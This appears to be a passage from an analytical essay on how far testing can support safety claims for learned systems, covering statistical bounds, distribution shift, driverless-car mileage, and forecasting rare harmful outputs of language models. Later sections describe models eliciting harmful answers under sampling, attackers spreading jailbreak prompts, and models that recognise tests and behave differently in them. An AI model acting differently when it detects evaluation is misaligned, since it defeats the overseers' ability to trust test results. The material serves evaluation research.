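Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a 95% guarantee holds only before the testers draw their sample. After that, the sample is either representative or misleading. The 95% describes how often this way of testing works, and turning it into a degree of belief about one particular system also requires a prior.

Step 4 fails if the cases are not independent. Suppose testers write 100 templates and use a program to turn each into 100 prompts. If the model either handles every variant of a template or fails on all of them, the testers have 10,000 results but only 100 independent ones, so the margin is 12 points.

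The system also has to be fixed before the test. Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024) explains that the ordinary law of large numbers covers one fixed hypothesis, so a developer who uses the data to choose among many needs a stronger law that covers all of them at once. If 1,000 versions of a system each have a true failure rate of 5%, fail independently of one another, and are tested on 400 cases, there is about an 80% chance that at least one fails on 8 cases or fewer. A developer who then picks the best version and quotes its test score will report a failure rate of 2% or less. To avoid this, the developer can use a margin that holds for all 1,000 versions together or test the chosen version on fresh cases. With 10,000 cases, the first option widens the margin from 1.2 percentage points to 2.2. Grote and colleagues conclude, strictly, that a developer can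 use a test set only once.

### No-free-lunch theorems

Hoeffding's bound applies to any finished system, however its developers produced it. Whether one way of learning from data is better justified than another is a separate question, and the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s seem to imply that none is.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with a person who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and predicts whether it will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls were. Each bowl is either tasty or not, so there are 8 possible histories over three days. A prediction method is any rule that gives a prediction for each possible past, and there are 128 such methods. Every method is right all three times in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. If all the histories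 are equally likely, every method therefore has an expected error rate of one half.

General theorems proved by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer imply that every learning algorithm that sorts cases into two classes has an expected error of one half on cases outside its training data, when all possible ways of assigning classes to cases get equal weight. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this sceptical reading, choosing the algorithm that does best on held-out data has no more formal justification than choosing the one that does worst.

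The sceptical argument depends mostly on weighting every possible history equally. If every history is equally likely, a thousand tasty breakfasts in a row still leave a fifty-fifty chance that tomorrow's will be tasty, so the average describes a world in which nobody can learn anything. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers another weighting must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has not justified the equal weighting either, and they doubt that assigning probabilities to whole worlds means much. They accept a weaker theorem that needs no weighting: for any rule that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well.

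They answer that many standard methods need a set of hypotheses from the user as well as data. One such method picks the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the set has k members and the n training cases are independent draws, the expected error rate of the chosen hypothesis is at most √(ln k / (2n)) above that of the best one in the set. With a million hypotheses and 10,000 cases, that is 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, picking the hypothesis with the most errors, approaches the worst member of the set equally fast. This is a good reason to prefer the first method, but only relative to the set, since the method will reliably find the least bad hypothesis even if all of them are bad.

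Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that this justification is never absolute. The choice of the set of hypotheses also needs a justification, which will rest on earlier inductions, and this soon leads back to Hume's problem. They also acknowledge that deep neural networks fit this account poorly, because it is hard to separate the method from the set of hypotheses. Grote and colleagues note that a large network can represent so many functions that it will fit pure noise. The theory then gives no useful guarantee about the network's performance on new cases.

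A fresh test avoids this difficulty because only one hypothesis, the trained network, is left by then. The no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict Hoeffding's bound either. In Wolpert's random world, the hospital's test would correctly show that the network is wrong about half the time. But the test cannot establish that next year's patients will come from the same distribution as the patients in the test.

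### Local facts

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, distinguish two inductions that people often conflate when they read a test score. In the first, the network generalizes from its training data to new cases, and the test measures how well it does this. In the second, people accept the premise that use will resemble the test. Learning theory cannot justify that premise without circularity, because it starts by assuming that all cases, including unseen ones, come from one distribution (or makes a weaker assumption of the same kind).

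The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposes a way to predict without showing that any method is reliable. It records how well several methods have predicted and averages their new predictions, giving far more weight to the methods that have been more successful. A theorem shows that, for suitable ways of scoring, the average's success rate after n rounds with m methods is at most 1.78√(ln m / n) below that of the best method, however the world changes. With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most about 8.5 percentage points. This does little to support a safety claim, because the best method available may still fail far too often, and because someone has to find out after each round which methods were right.

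Another approach is Norton's (2003). In *A Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that every good induction needs a licence from facts about its subject matter. He compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. Chemists rely on inferences like the first after measuring a few samples, but the second is weak because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. The first is licensed by the fact that samples of the same element generally have the same physical properties, though there are exceptions such as sulphur, which comes in forms with different melting points.

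Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep general methods and supply them with local assumptions, whereas Norton rejects all general schemes, including Bayesian ones. The difference hardly matters for the hospital. On either view, the 3% from the London test supports a prediction about next year's patients only as far as there are facts connecting the two groups, such as that the hospital will keep admitting the same kinds of patient and using the same monitors and sedation practices. Patients in general seem to vary as wax does, unlike bismuth, so a result from one group may not hold for another.

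The facts that license inductive inferences need justifying too. The philosopher Tom Kelly argued this by imagining someone just before they gain their first piece of inductive knowledge. They know only what they have observed and what follows from it by logic. To infer anything further, they must already know a fact that licenses the inference, and nothing they know is general enough.

Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, replies that scientists can adopt a hypothesis provisionally, use it to license inferences, and find support for it later, so support does not have to run only from observations to ever more general facts. In a mature science, the results support one another. Results in mechanics, heat, chemistry and electricity all support the conservation of energy, for example. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, thinks that Norton's theory still fails to dissolve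 Hume's problem. If a fact can license an inference when nobody knows it, then a believer in universal rules of induction could equally say that the world's uniformity licenses those rules, even if nobody knows that the world is uniform. If somebody has to know the fact, the regress of justification returns.

A regulator needs somebody to know the licensing fact, since a hospital can't act on a fact that nobody knows. Norton's reply is persuasive for bismuth, which has two centuries of chemistry behind it. It is less persuasive for learned systems, because we have few established facts about which changes in the input leave a network's behaviour unchanged. But testers can sometimes make a licensing fact true, for example by choosing test cases at random from the hospital's list of admissions. Nobody then has to assume that the tested patients resemble the others on the list. That assumption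 is still needed for next year's patients, who were not on the list.

### What distribution shift does to the bound

Let P be the test distribution and Q the deployment distribution, each covering both what the monitors show and what happens to the patients. The total variation distance between P and Q is the most that any event's probability can differ between them. System failure is an event, so the failure rate in use is at most the true failure rate under test conditions plus this distance.

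Now suppose that 0.1% of use consists of situations that never occur in the test distribution. These situations have probability 0 under P and 0.001 under Q, so the distance between P and Q is at least 0.001. More testing shrinks the sampling margin but does not reduce this distance.

| Test cases | Sampling margin at 95% (percentage points) | Margin plus 0.1 for untested situations |
|---|---|---|
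| 10,000 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.10 |

For a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, 0.1% is 100,000 conversations. The system may handle all of them well, because the bound is only an upper limit. But to justify a bound below 0.1%, the developer needs another kind of evidence. For example, a simple program in front of the ventilator network could refer every patient with readings outside the tested range to a doctor, and an engineer can check that program by reading it.

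The bound is often too loose to use. Suppose that 80% of the recommended removals in the test were for patients recovering from surgery, with a mistake rate of 2%, and 20% were for patients with pneumonia, with a mistake rate of 7%. The overall mistake rate is 3%. At a second hospital, each group accounts for half of the recommended removals. If nothing else differs, the total variation distance is 0.3, and the bound allows a mistake rate of up to 33%.

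Reweighting does much better here. The testers count each surgical case as 50/80 = 0.625 of a case and each pneumonia case as 50/20 = 2.5 cases, so that the old test matches the new hospital's mix of cases. The estimate is 4.5%, just inside the limit.

Each weight is the share of a kind of case in use divided by its share in the test, so the method works only if every kind of case found in use also occurs in the test, a condition called overlap. Suppose 2% of the removals at the second hospital are for patients with a muscle-wasting disease, whom the London test did not include, and the rest split evenly as before. Their weight would be 2 divided by 0, which is undefined. The tested groups contribute 4.4 percentage points to the mistake rate and the untested group anything from 0 to 2, so the true rate could be above or below the 5% limit. A little overlap isn't much better than none, because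 the estimate then depends heavily on a few cases. If 10 of the 10,000 test cases had involved this disease, each would have a weight of 20, and one more mistake among them would raise the estimate as much as 20 more mistakes would in the unweighted test.

Reweighting also assumes that the system makes mistakes equally often on the same kind of patient in both places. Grote and colleagues describe how this sort of assumption failed when the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated and many of its early symptoms stopped being useful for diagnosis. A network trained on those symptoms would have misdiagnosed even patients who looked exactly like the ones in its test. They also describe shifts that result from using the system, as when financial models change the markets they predict. Nurses who learn that the ventilator network uses sedation as an input might start sedating patients more lightly to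 get a recommendation.

### Does a general-purpose model have a deployment distribution?

Unlike a single hospital ward, which has a fairly definite mix of patients, a language model that anyone can use for anything has a definite mix of requests only in retrospect. After a month of use, the company that runs it has a log of those requests. A random sample of that log satisfies the conditions of Hoeffding's bound quite well, so it supports a claim about that month.

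Safety claims are usually about the coming months, often for a model that nobody has used yet. The company could test the new model on the old model's log, but people's requests depend on what they think a model can do, and a more capable model attracts new uses. Later requests in a conversation also depend on the model's earlier answers. An agent, a model that acts over many steps, partly creates its own situations, so replaying another model's log tests it on cases it might never have reached and omits others that it would reach.

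Attackers' inputs are even harder to sample, because attackers choose them after the test is over. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 test prompts. Someone who finds a prompt that causes a failure can post it online, and thousands of others can then send only that prompt. The failure rate on their prompts is 100%, even though the model has not changed and the test was accurate.

Instead of assuming a single mix of uses, a developer can report a separate failure rate for each kind of use. In the hospital example, the mistake rate is at most 7% for any mix of surgical and pneumonia patients, as long as the rates within the two groups hold. This approach requires more test cases, since 100 kinds of use at 10,000 cases each come to a million, and it doesn't cover kinds of use that nobody listed. Still, separate rates seem better suited to a general-purpose model than one overall figure, which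 is only as reliable as the forecast of what people will ask.

### From the model to the deployed system

So far the system tested has been the same as the system used, but with language models the two often differ. Companies put the model inside a larger system, with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's messages), memory, search and other tools. Engineers call these additions scaffolding.

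*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a May 2026 position paper by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, represents deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S the scaffolding and C the context, including the users and whoever oversees the system. Two clinics might use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One relays the model's first answer, while the other has it ask about medical history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently with identical weights, so no test of the weights alone could distinguish them. M determines B only if S and C are fixed or make no difference.

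An audit and an experiment support the argument. In the audit, two trained coders scored 16 well-known benchmarks, or standard test sets, on whether they measure eight features of how a system works with its users. None measured whether a model helps its user check the answer. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a company's rules, even partly measured whether users can steer how the model reaches the answer. The coders agreed on 120 of 128 scores.

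In the experiment, three models answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, which made 180 transcripts. Coders who did not know which prompt lay behind a transcript scored it from 0 to 2 on three of the eight features. These are the average scores for helping the user check the answer, on the 12 questions that left out something important:

| Model | Plain prompt | Ask for missing details first | Propose a plan first | Help the user check the answer |
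|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A test under the plain prompt would have ranked Llama far above Claude, but the fourth prompt reverses the order. This shows that a model's score can be a misleading guide to a system built on it. However, the effect of the prompts was statistically significant only for Claude. For the other two models it was not significant on any of the three features, though with 12 answers per cell the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only the system prompt was varied, and none of the scored features is a harm, so other experiments are needed to measure how much scaffolding changes the rate of dangerous behaviour.

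One objection that Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss is that laboratories can repeat and compare only tests of the bare model, since every deployment is different. They answer that laboratories could agree on a few standard scaffolds and test every model in each. Another is that companies already monitor their products in use. They reply that clicks and completed tasks measure whether a product serves the company, not whether users can catch its mistakes. They also concede that their eight features come largely from research on how people work with computers, and that safety researchers might have picked others.

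Their argument allows inferences from model to system when there is evidence about how the two are connected. If a model behaves well under fifty varied scaffolds, that is some reason to expect the same under the next, though this further induction needs its own licensing facts. They also suggest that evidence about a model gives only an "upper bound" for claims about the deployed system. If this means that a system can't do better than its model, their own experiment is a counterexample, because one system prompt raised Claude's score from 0.42 to 2.00. A filter that blocks dangerous answers can also make a system safer than the model inside it.

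Their practical proposal is to replace "model M is aligned" with "model M under scaffold S in context C scores X" on a named feature. The second claim is close to the five-part claim about the ventilator. A company that rewrites its system prompt after testing would then need new evidence, as the hospital would if it moved the cut-off score.

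## How much can be concluded from testing without failures

Suppose a company fixes the model, the scaffold and the context, tests the complete system on n independent random cases from its use, and sees no failures. Hoeffding's bound is loose for such a result, and there is a shorter and sharper calculation:

1. If the system fails on each case with probability p, it gets through one case with probability 1 − p and through n independent cases with probability (1 − p)^n.
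2. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 20 / (−ln(1 − p)).
3. For small p, −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p, and ln 20 is about 3, so n is about 3/p.

By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in n cases can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. For 10,000 cases that is 0.03%, compared with 1.2% from Hoeffding's bound. To show with the same confidence that the ventilator system meets its limit of 1 in 20, testers need 59 recommended removals without a mistake. A system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean run. As before, the 95% describes the test, not the probability that this system is safe.

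### The RAND calculation

In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether test-driving could show that driverless cars are safe. In 2013 the United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate per mile) before its makers could claim, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

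Fortune (2016) quoted Susan Paddock, a co-author of the report, as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Cars as deadly as human drivers would complete 10 million miles without a death about nine times in ten, and cars ten times as deadly would do so one time in three.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has nearly reached the required mileage, reporting a total of 270 million autonomous miles in September (Waymo 2026). But the rule of three applies to one unchanged system that has run without failures, and companies update their software as they drive. Waymo's own safety analysis instead compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, and reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles up to March 2026. Such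 crashes are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. The death rate remains less certain.

Some systems must be so reliable that failure-free testing alone could not feasibly show that they meet the requirement. Two 1993 papers reached this conclusion, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli. They considered software such as flight controls, where the usual limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this limit takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Zhao, Salako and colleagues restate the two papers' conclusion in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

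Littlewood and Strigini also gave a Bayesian version of the argument. If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely and then sees n hours without a failure, the probability of another n hours without one is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is barely more than a half when n is large. Butler and Finelli examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote. This helps greatly if the versions fail independently, but confirming independence requires measuring joint failures that are as rare as the failures in question.

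### Conservative Bayesian inference

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one of the researchers behind the 2020 paper objected that RAND had considered only a car's mileage. Nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence in its safety before it reaches the road, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

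An ordinary Bayesian answer needs a complete prior, with a probability for every range of failure rates. Engineers rarely have evidence for that much detail, and when the data contain no failures, details that they made up can decide the result. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part of the prior that an assessor can defend, and assumes the worst about the rest. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply it to RAND's example. Without any deaths, the method works like this:

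1. The assessor names an engineering goal ε and the probability θ that the car already meets it. Here ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundred times better than human drivers. The assessor says nothing else about the failure rate.
2. The claim to be supported is that the rate is below p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the human rate.
3. Infinitely many complete priors fit the assessor's statement, and the method looks for the one that leaves the claim with the lowest probability after the test. The share θ has to lie at or below ε, and clean miles help it least if all of it lies exactly at ε. The share 1 − θ has to lie above ε. Any of it between ε and p would make the claim true, so the worst prior has none there. Clean miles reduce the rest least if it lies just above p.
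4. The worst prior therefore has only two points, θ at ε and 1 − θ at p. After n clean miles, the odds in favour of the claim are θ/(1 − θ) multiplied by exp(n(p − ε)).
5. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues give the results for θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

| Prior probability that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
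|---|---|
| 0.01 | 699 million |
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | None |

A conservative method can require only a quarter of RAND's mileage because its conservatism is relative to the assessor's stated beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress this in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. If the prior confidence of 0.9 is too high, the method doesn't correct it. In that row, most of the final confidence comes from the prior. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so 69 million miles of driving only slightly more than double them.

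The two-point prior shows the least confidence that the assessor's stated beliefs can justify. If that minimum is still 95%, the details that the assessor left open don't matter. No sensible engineer thinks that a car's death rate must be one of exactly two numbers, but this doesn't count against the method, because the prior isn't meant to describe anyone's opinion.

For the same reason, no amount of testing supports a bound tighter than the goal. Suppose the company wants to claim that its car is a thousand times safer than human drivers, which means a rate ten times lower than ε. The assessor has said only that the rate is probably at or below ε. A prior that puts the whole 0.9 exactly at ε fits that statement and gives any lower rate a probability of zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies prior probabilities, so clean miles can't raise a probability that starts at zero. The assessor needs a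 separate reason to give the tighter bound a positive prior probability. Testing can support claims just above the goal, but they require a lot of it because p − ε is then tiny. With θ = 0.9, showing that the rate is no more than 10% above the goal takes about 69 billion clean miles, compared with 25 billion under the rule of three.

A single death greatly increases the mileage needed to show that a car is as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since a tyre or an engine can always fail. After a death, the worst prior for the claim puts the share θ at 10⁻¹⁵ instead of ε, because a car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against it. With θ = 0.9, the required mileage rises from 69 million to about 1.56 billion.

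### Sources of a prior for a learned system

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could come from the record of similar systems. Engineers would look at systems that had been checked equally carefully and thought free of safety faults, and count how many turned out to be so after long use. Simulated driving could provide further evidence. Their main hope is a separate safety subsystem that does something simple, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, and uses no machine learning. Engineers could verify it by conventional methods, and the 0.9 would then rest more on the subsystem than on the network that drives the car.

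Some harms from language models allow a similar arrangement. A short program can cap how much money a model spends, or cut it off from the internet, without interpreting anything the model writes. But a program that recognises dangerous chemical advice has to interpret language, so it will probably be a learned system too, and its own prior will need to be justified. A new kind of model also has few past records to support a prior. If developers use good simulator results to justify the 0.9, they can't also count those results among the n clean cases. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet found a way to support priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

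The problem is much smaller for modest claims. If the goal is 1 failure in 10,000 and the claim is 1 in 1,000, the formula requires about 830 tests without failures when θ is 0.9 and about 5,700 when it is 0.1. A sceptic still needs about seven times as many tests as an optimist, but a chatbot's developer can run 5,700 in an afternoon, which is enough for both.

### Doubts about independence

All these calculations assume that each case is independent of the others. Test prompts made from a few templates break that assumption, and so does ordinary use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in road conditions. An early failure can also corrupt a program's internal state and make later failures more likely.

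It might seem that dependence only means discounting the number of tests, so that more clean running would always help at least a little. Salako and Zhao show that it can eventually reduce confidence. The following numbers are invented, apart from the limit of 1 in 100 and the goal of 1 in 10,000, which are in an example by Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. An assessor gives a probability of 0.9 to a system that fails independently at exactly the goal rate. A probability of 0.001 goes to a system that has a 99% chance of being in a good state, in which it never fails, and otherwise fails every time. (Assume that its overall failure rate is just over the limit.)

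A system failing at the goal rate would be expected to fail about ten times in 100,000 runs, so its chance of having no failures is about 1 in 22,000. The unsafe two-state system's chance is 99%. After 100,000 clean runs, the odds are therefore about 24 to 1 in favour of the two-state system, although it started out 900 times less likely.

This collapse depends on the pessimistic assumption that the good system exactly meets its goal. If the assessor could also justify a substantial probability that the software has no faults at all, a long run without failures would favour that hypothesis and confidence would stay high. Such a probability is hard to justify for a learned system. Salako and Muhammad cite an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors. Testers can do more about the other possible explanation, a long good spell, which they can make unlikely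 by changing the conditions often.

### Incomplete records and changed conditions

A test record may also show no failures because nobody noticed them. If reviewers catch only half of a chatbot's harmful answers, 10,000 conversations without a recorded failure support an upper limit of 0.06% on the failure rate, rather than the 0.03% they would support if reviewers caught every one. Salako and Muhammad describe a further difficulty for driverless cars with a monitor that can block the car's planned moves. When the monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to simulate it to tell whether the braking was a mistake.

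Some logs record that a monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly. The missing detail makes no difference to conservative inference when there are no failures, but after one failure the difference can be unlimited. Suppose the failure was a missed danger, and the assessor's evidence doesn't rule out that good monitors never miss one. Under the worst prior, any monitor that has missed a danger is a bad one, so no number of clean runs can restore confidence. An assessor whose log records only "one failure" would calculate that a finite number is enough. Leaving out the type of failure therefore makes the result more optimistic, even though the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor left open.

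Old miles can also become less relevant when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a way to give old evidence partial weight. Their example is a car that has driven through a winter without failure and now faces summer, when bad weather is rarer. The assessor assigns a probability of 0.9 that summer is no more dangerous for the car than winter, and 0.8 that the car meets a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 traffic scenarios in each season. The claim to be supported is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. They calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios support this claim only as much as about 120 summer ones would. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the winter evidence raises confidence in the claim from 0.844 to 0.899. More winter driving then adds almost nothing,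 because it can't show whether the two seasons are comparable.

They leave software updates to future work. It is tempting to rely on trends here. Waymo reported 528 occasions over 51 months on which a human driver took over from the software, and Zhao and colleagues fitted several standard models of improving software to them. The best models put the typical distance to the next takeover at 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They warn against using such forecasts for safety decisions, since the latest update may have made the car much worse and the trend wouldn't show it until the next failure. Strictly, then, an update sets the count of clean miles back to zero unless there is a separate argument that the new version is no worse. (A change to a more capable model needs a stronger argument still.)

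### Staged deployment

If a company leaves its system unchanged, the first period of use can provide evidence for the next. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains the idea with aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had by then made more than 62 million flights, but flight tests before certification might total only about 1,000. Those tests can't support a prediction for the type's whole lifetime, but regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, the longer record can support six more months with a larger fleet. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini formalized this for driverless cars in 2022 as "confidence bootstrapping".

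Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software has no dangerous fault and says nothing about its failure rate if it has one. After n clean flights, the worst compatible prior gives these probabilities that the next stage will also be clean:

| Length of the next stage | Lowest probability of no failure |
|---|---|
| n/10 flights | 99.6% |
| n flights | 97.4% |
| 10n flights | 92.7% |

Each short stage therefore carries little risk, and the next stage can safely be longer as the record grows. But the prior leaves a 10% chance that a dangerous fault exists, and taking small steps doesn't remove it. If nobody changes the system, the chance of at least one failure is the same whether a given number of flights is flown in stages or all at once. Staging helps because a failure will probably happen while the fleet is small, and people can then stop and repair the fault before it does more damage.

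This works for harms that a company can survive and learn from. It offers much less protection against a harm so large that even one instance would be unacceptable. It also requires the system to stay unchanged long enough to build up a record, but language model companies often replace a model within months.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Testers who count only failures record near misses as successes. Near misses can be measured in language models because the models choose their words at random, according to calculated probabilities. The same question can therefore get a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always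 chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Their forecast has four steps:

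1. Take a random sample of queries, say 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability P of each.
2. Convert each P into a score, −ln(−ln P), which rises as P rises.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in 100,000, for example, would exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

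The straight line means that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks in magnitude by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. A thousand tests could therefore all pass and still support a forecast that the worst query in 100,000 will produce the behaviour in about one attempt in ten.

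For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of judging whole answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the result for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their versions without safety training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. When they sampled real answers from another model, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

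These are good results for predictions about events outside the sample. But the largest deployment in the experiments was about a thousand times the size of the test, while a billion deployment queries would be a million times the size of a 1,000-query test. The researchers also drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution and did not study distribution shift or attackers who adapt.

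Extrapolating from a test to a deployment depends on the shape of the tail, the small share of queries with the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line under fairly general conditions, but it doesn't guarantee one for a particular model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate the assumption that the line stays nearly straight out to the size of the deployment from the assumption that the test includes the kinds of query that will turn out worst. They illustrate the second with a model that complies with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion real ones would contain about a hundred. If the dangerous prompts are of a different kind from the rest, the top ten scores in the test come from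 the wrong kind of query for predicting these failures.

Their experiment shows this is a practical concern. On real user prompts labelled "toxic", they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

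Angell and colleagues improve the measurements that go into the forecast. They push a copy of the model towards harmful answers by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how much likelier or less likely it was under the original model. This gives about the same estimates as plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, so 500 answers can be enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. (The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.)

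The estimates depended heavily on wording. For one request to the model Phi-4, a harmless-looking rephrasing raised the probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst case among unseen queries from a random 30% of their 7,725 rephrasings. But each request had 25 rephrasings, so nearly every request appeared in both the 30% sample and the unseen queries, and the result provides little evidence about new kinds of requests.

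Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error, with a safeguard to keep it from becoming riskier in the process. In a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new inputs by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. The method works by training the model on rare inputs, so the developer must already have some. If nobody has collected a certain kind of attack, the mock deployments won't include it, and the training gives no particular reason to expect the model's response to it to fit the forecast.

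## When a passed test is strong evidence, and when a system can recognise a test

The calculations for failure-free testing assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in the same situation in use. A language model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in the two. How much this weakens a safety claim depends on how strongly a passed test would otherwise support it.

### How far a pass raises the odds

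A pass supports a safety claim only if safe systems are more likely to pass than unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a safe system passes divided by the probability that an unsafe one does. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds of safety before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass.

Suppose an assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a system is safe, a probability of 90%.

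| Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Odds of safety after a pass | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 90 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

In the third row every system passes, so the assessor learns nothing from a pass. The problem in the fourth row is easier to overlook because nine models in ten fail the test. Safe models fail it as often as unsafe ones, so a pass is no reason to think a model safe.

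The likelihood ratio also depends on the choice of test cases. In CoinRun, when the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that seeks the coin and one that just goes right are equally likely to succeed, so a success has a ratio of 1. When Armstrong and colleagues moved the coin, going right still succeeded 55.5% of the time. If a coin-seeking agent always gets the coin, each success on a level with a moved coin multiplies the odds in favour of coin-seeking by 1.8, and ten successes in a row multiply them by about 360.

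Ratios multiply like this only when the tests are independent among safe systems and among unsafe ones. Two tests that each let through 10% of unsafe systems give a combined ratio of 100 if passing the first makes an unsafe system no more likely to pass the second. If the same 10% pass both, the second test adds no evidence.

### Severe tests

Philosophers of science made a similar demand long before anyone tested a neural network. Karl Popper held that no number of successes makes a theory probable. He called a theory corroborated when it had survived serious attempts to refute it. But corroboration only describes past performance, and Popper denied that it gives any reason to expect future success. It is therefore little help to a hospital that has to make decisions about next year's patients.

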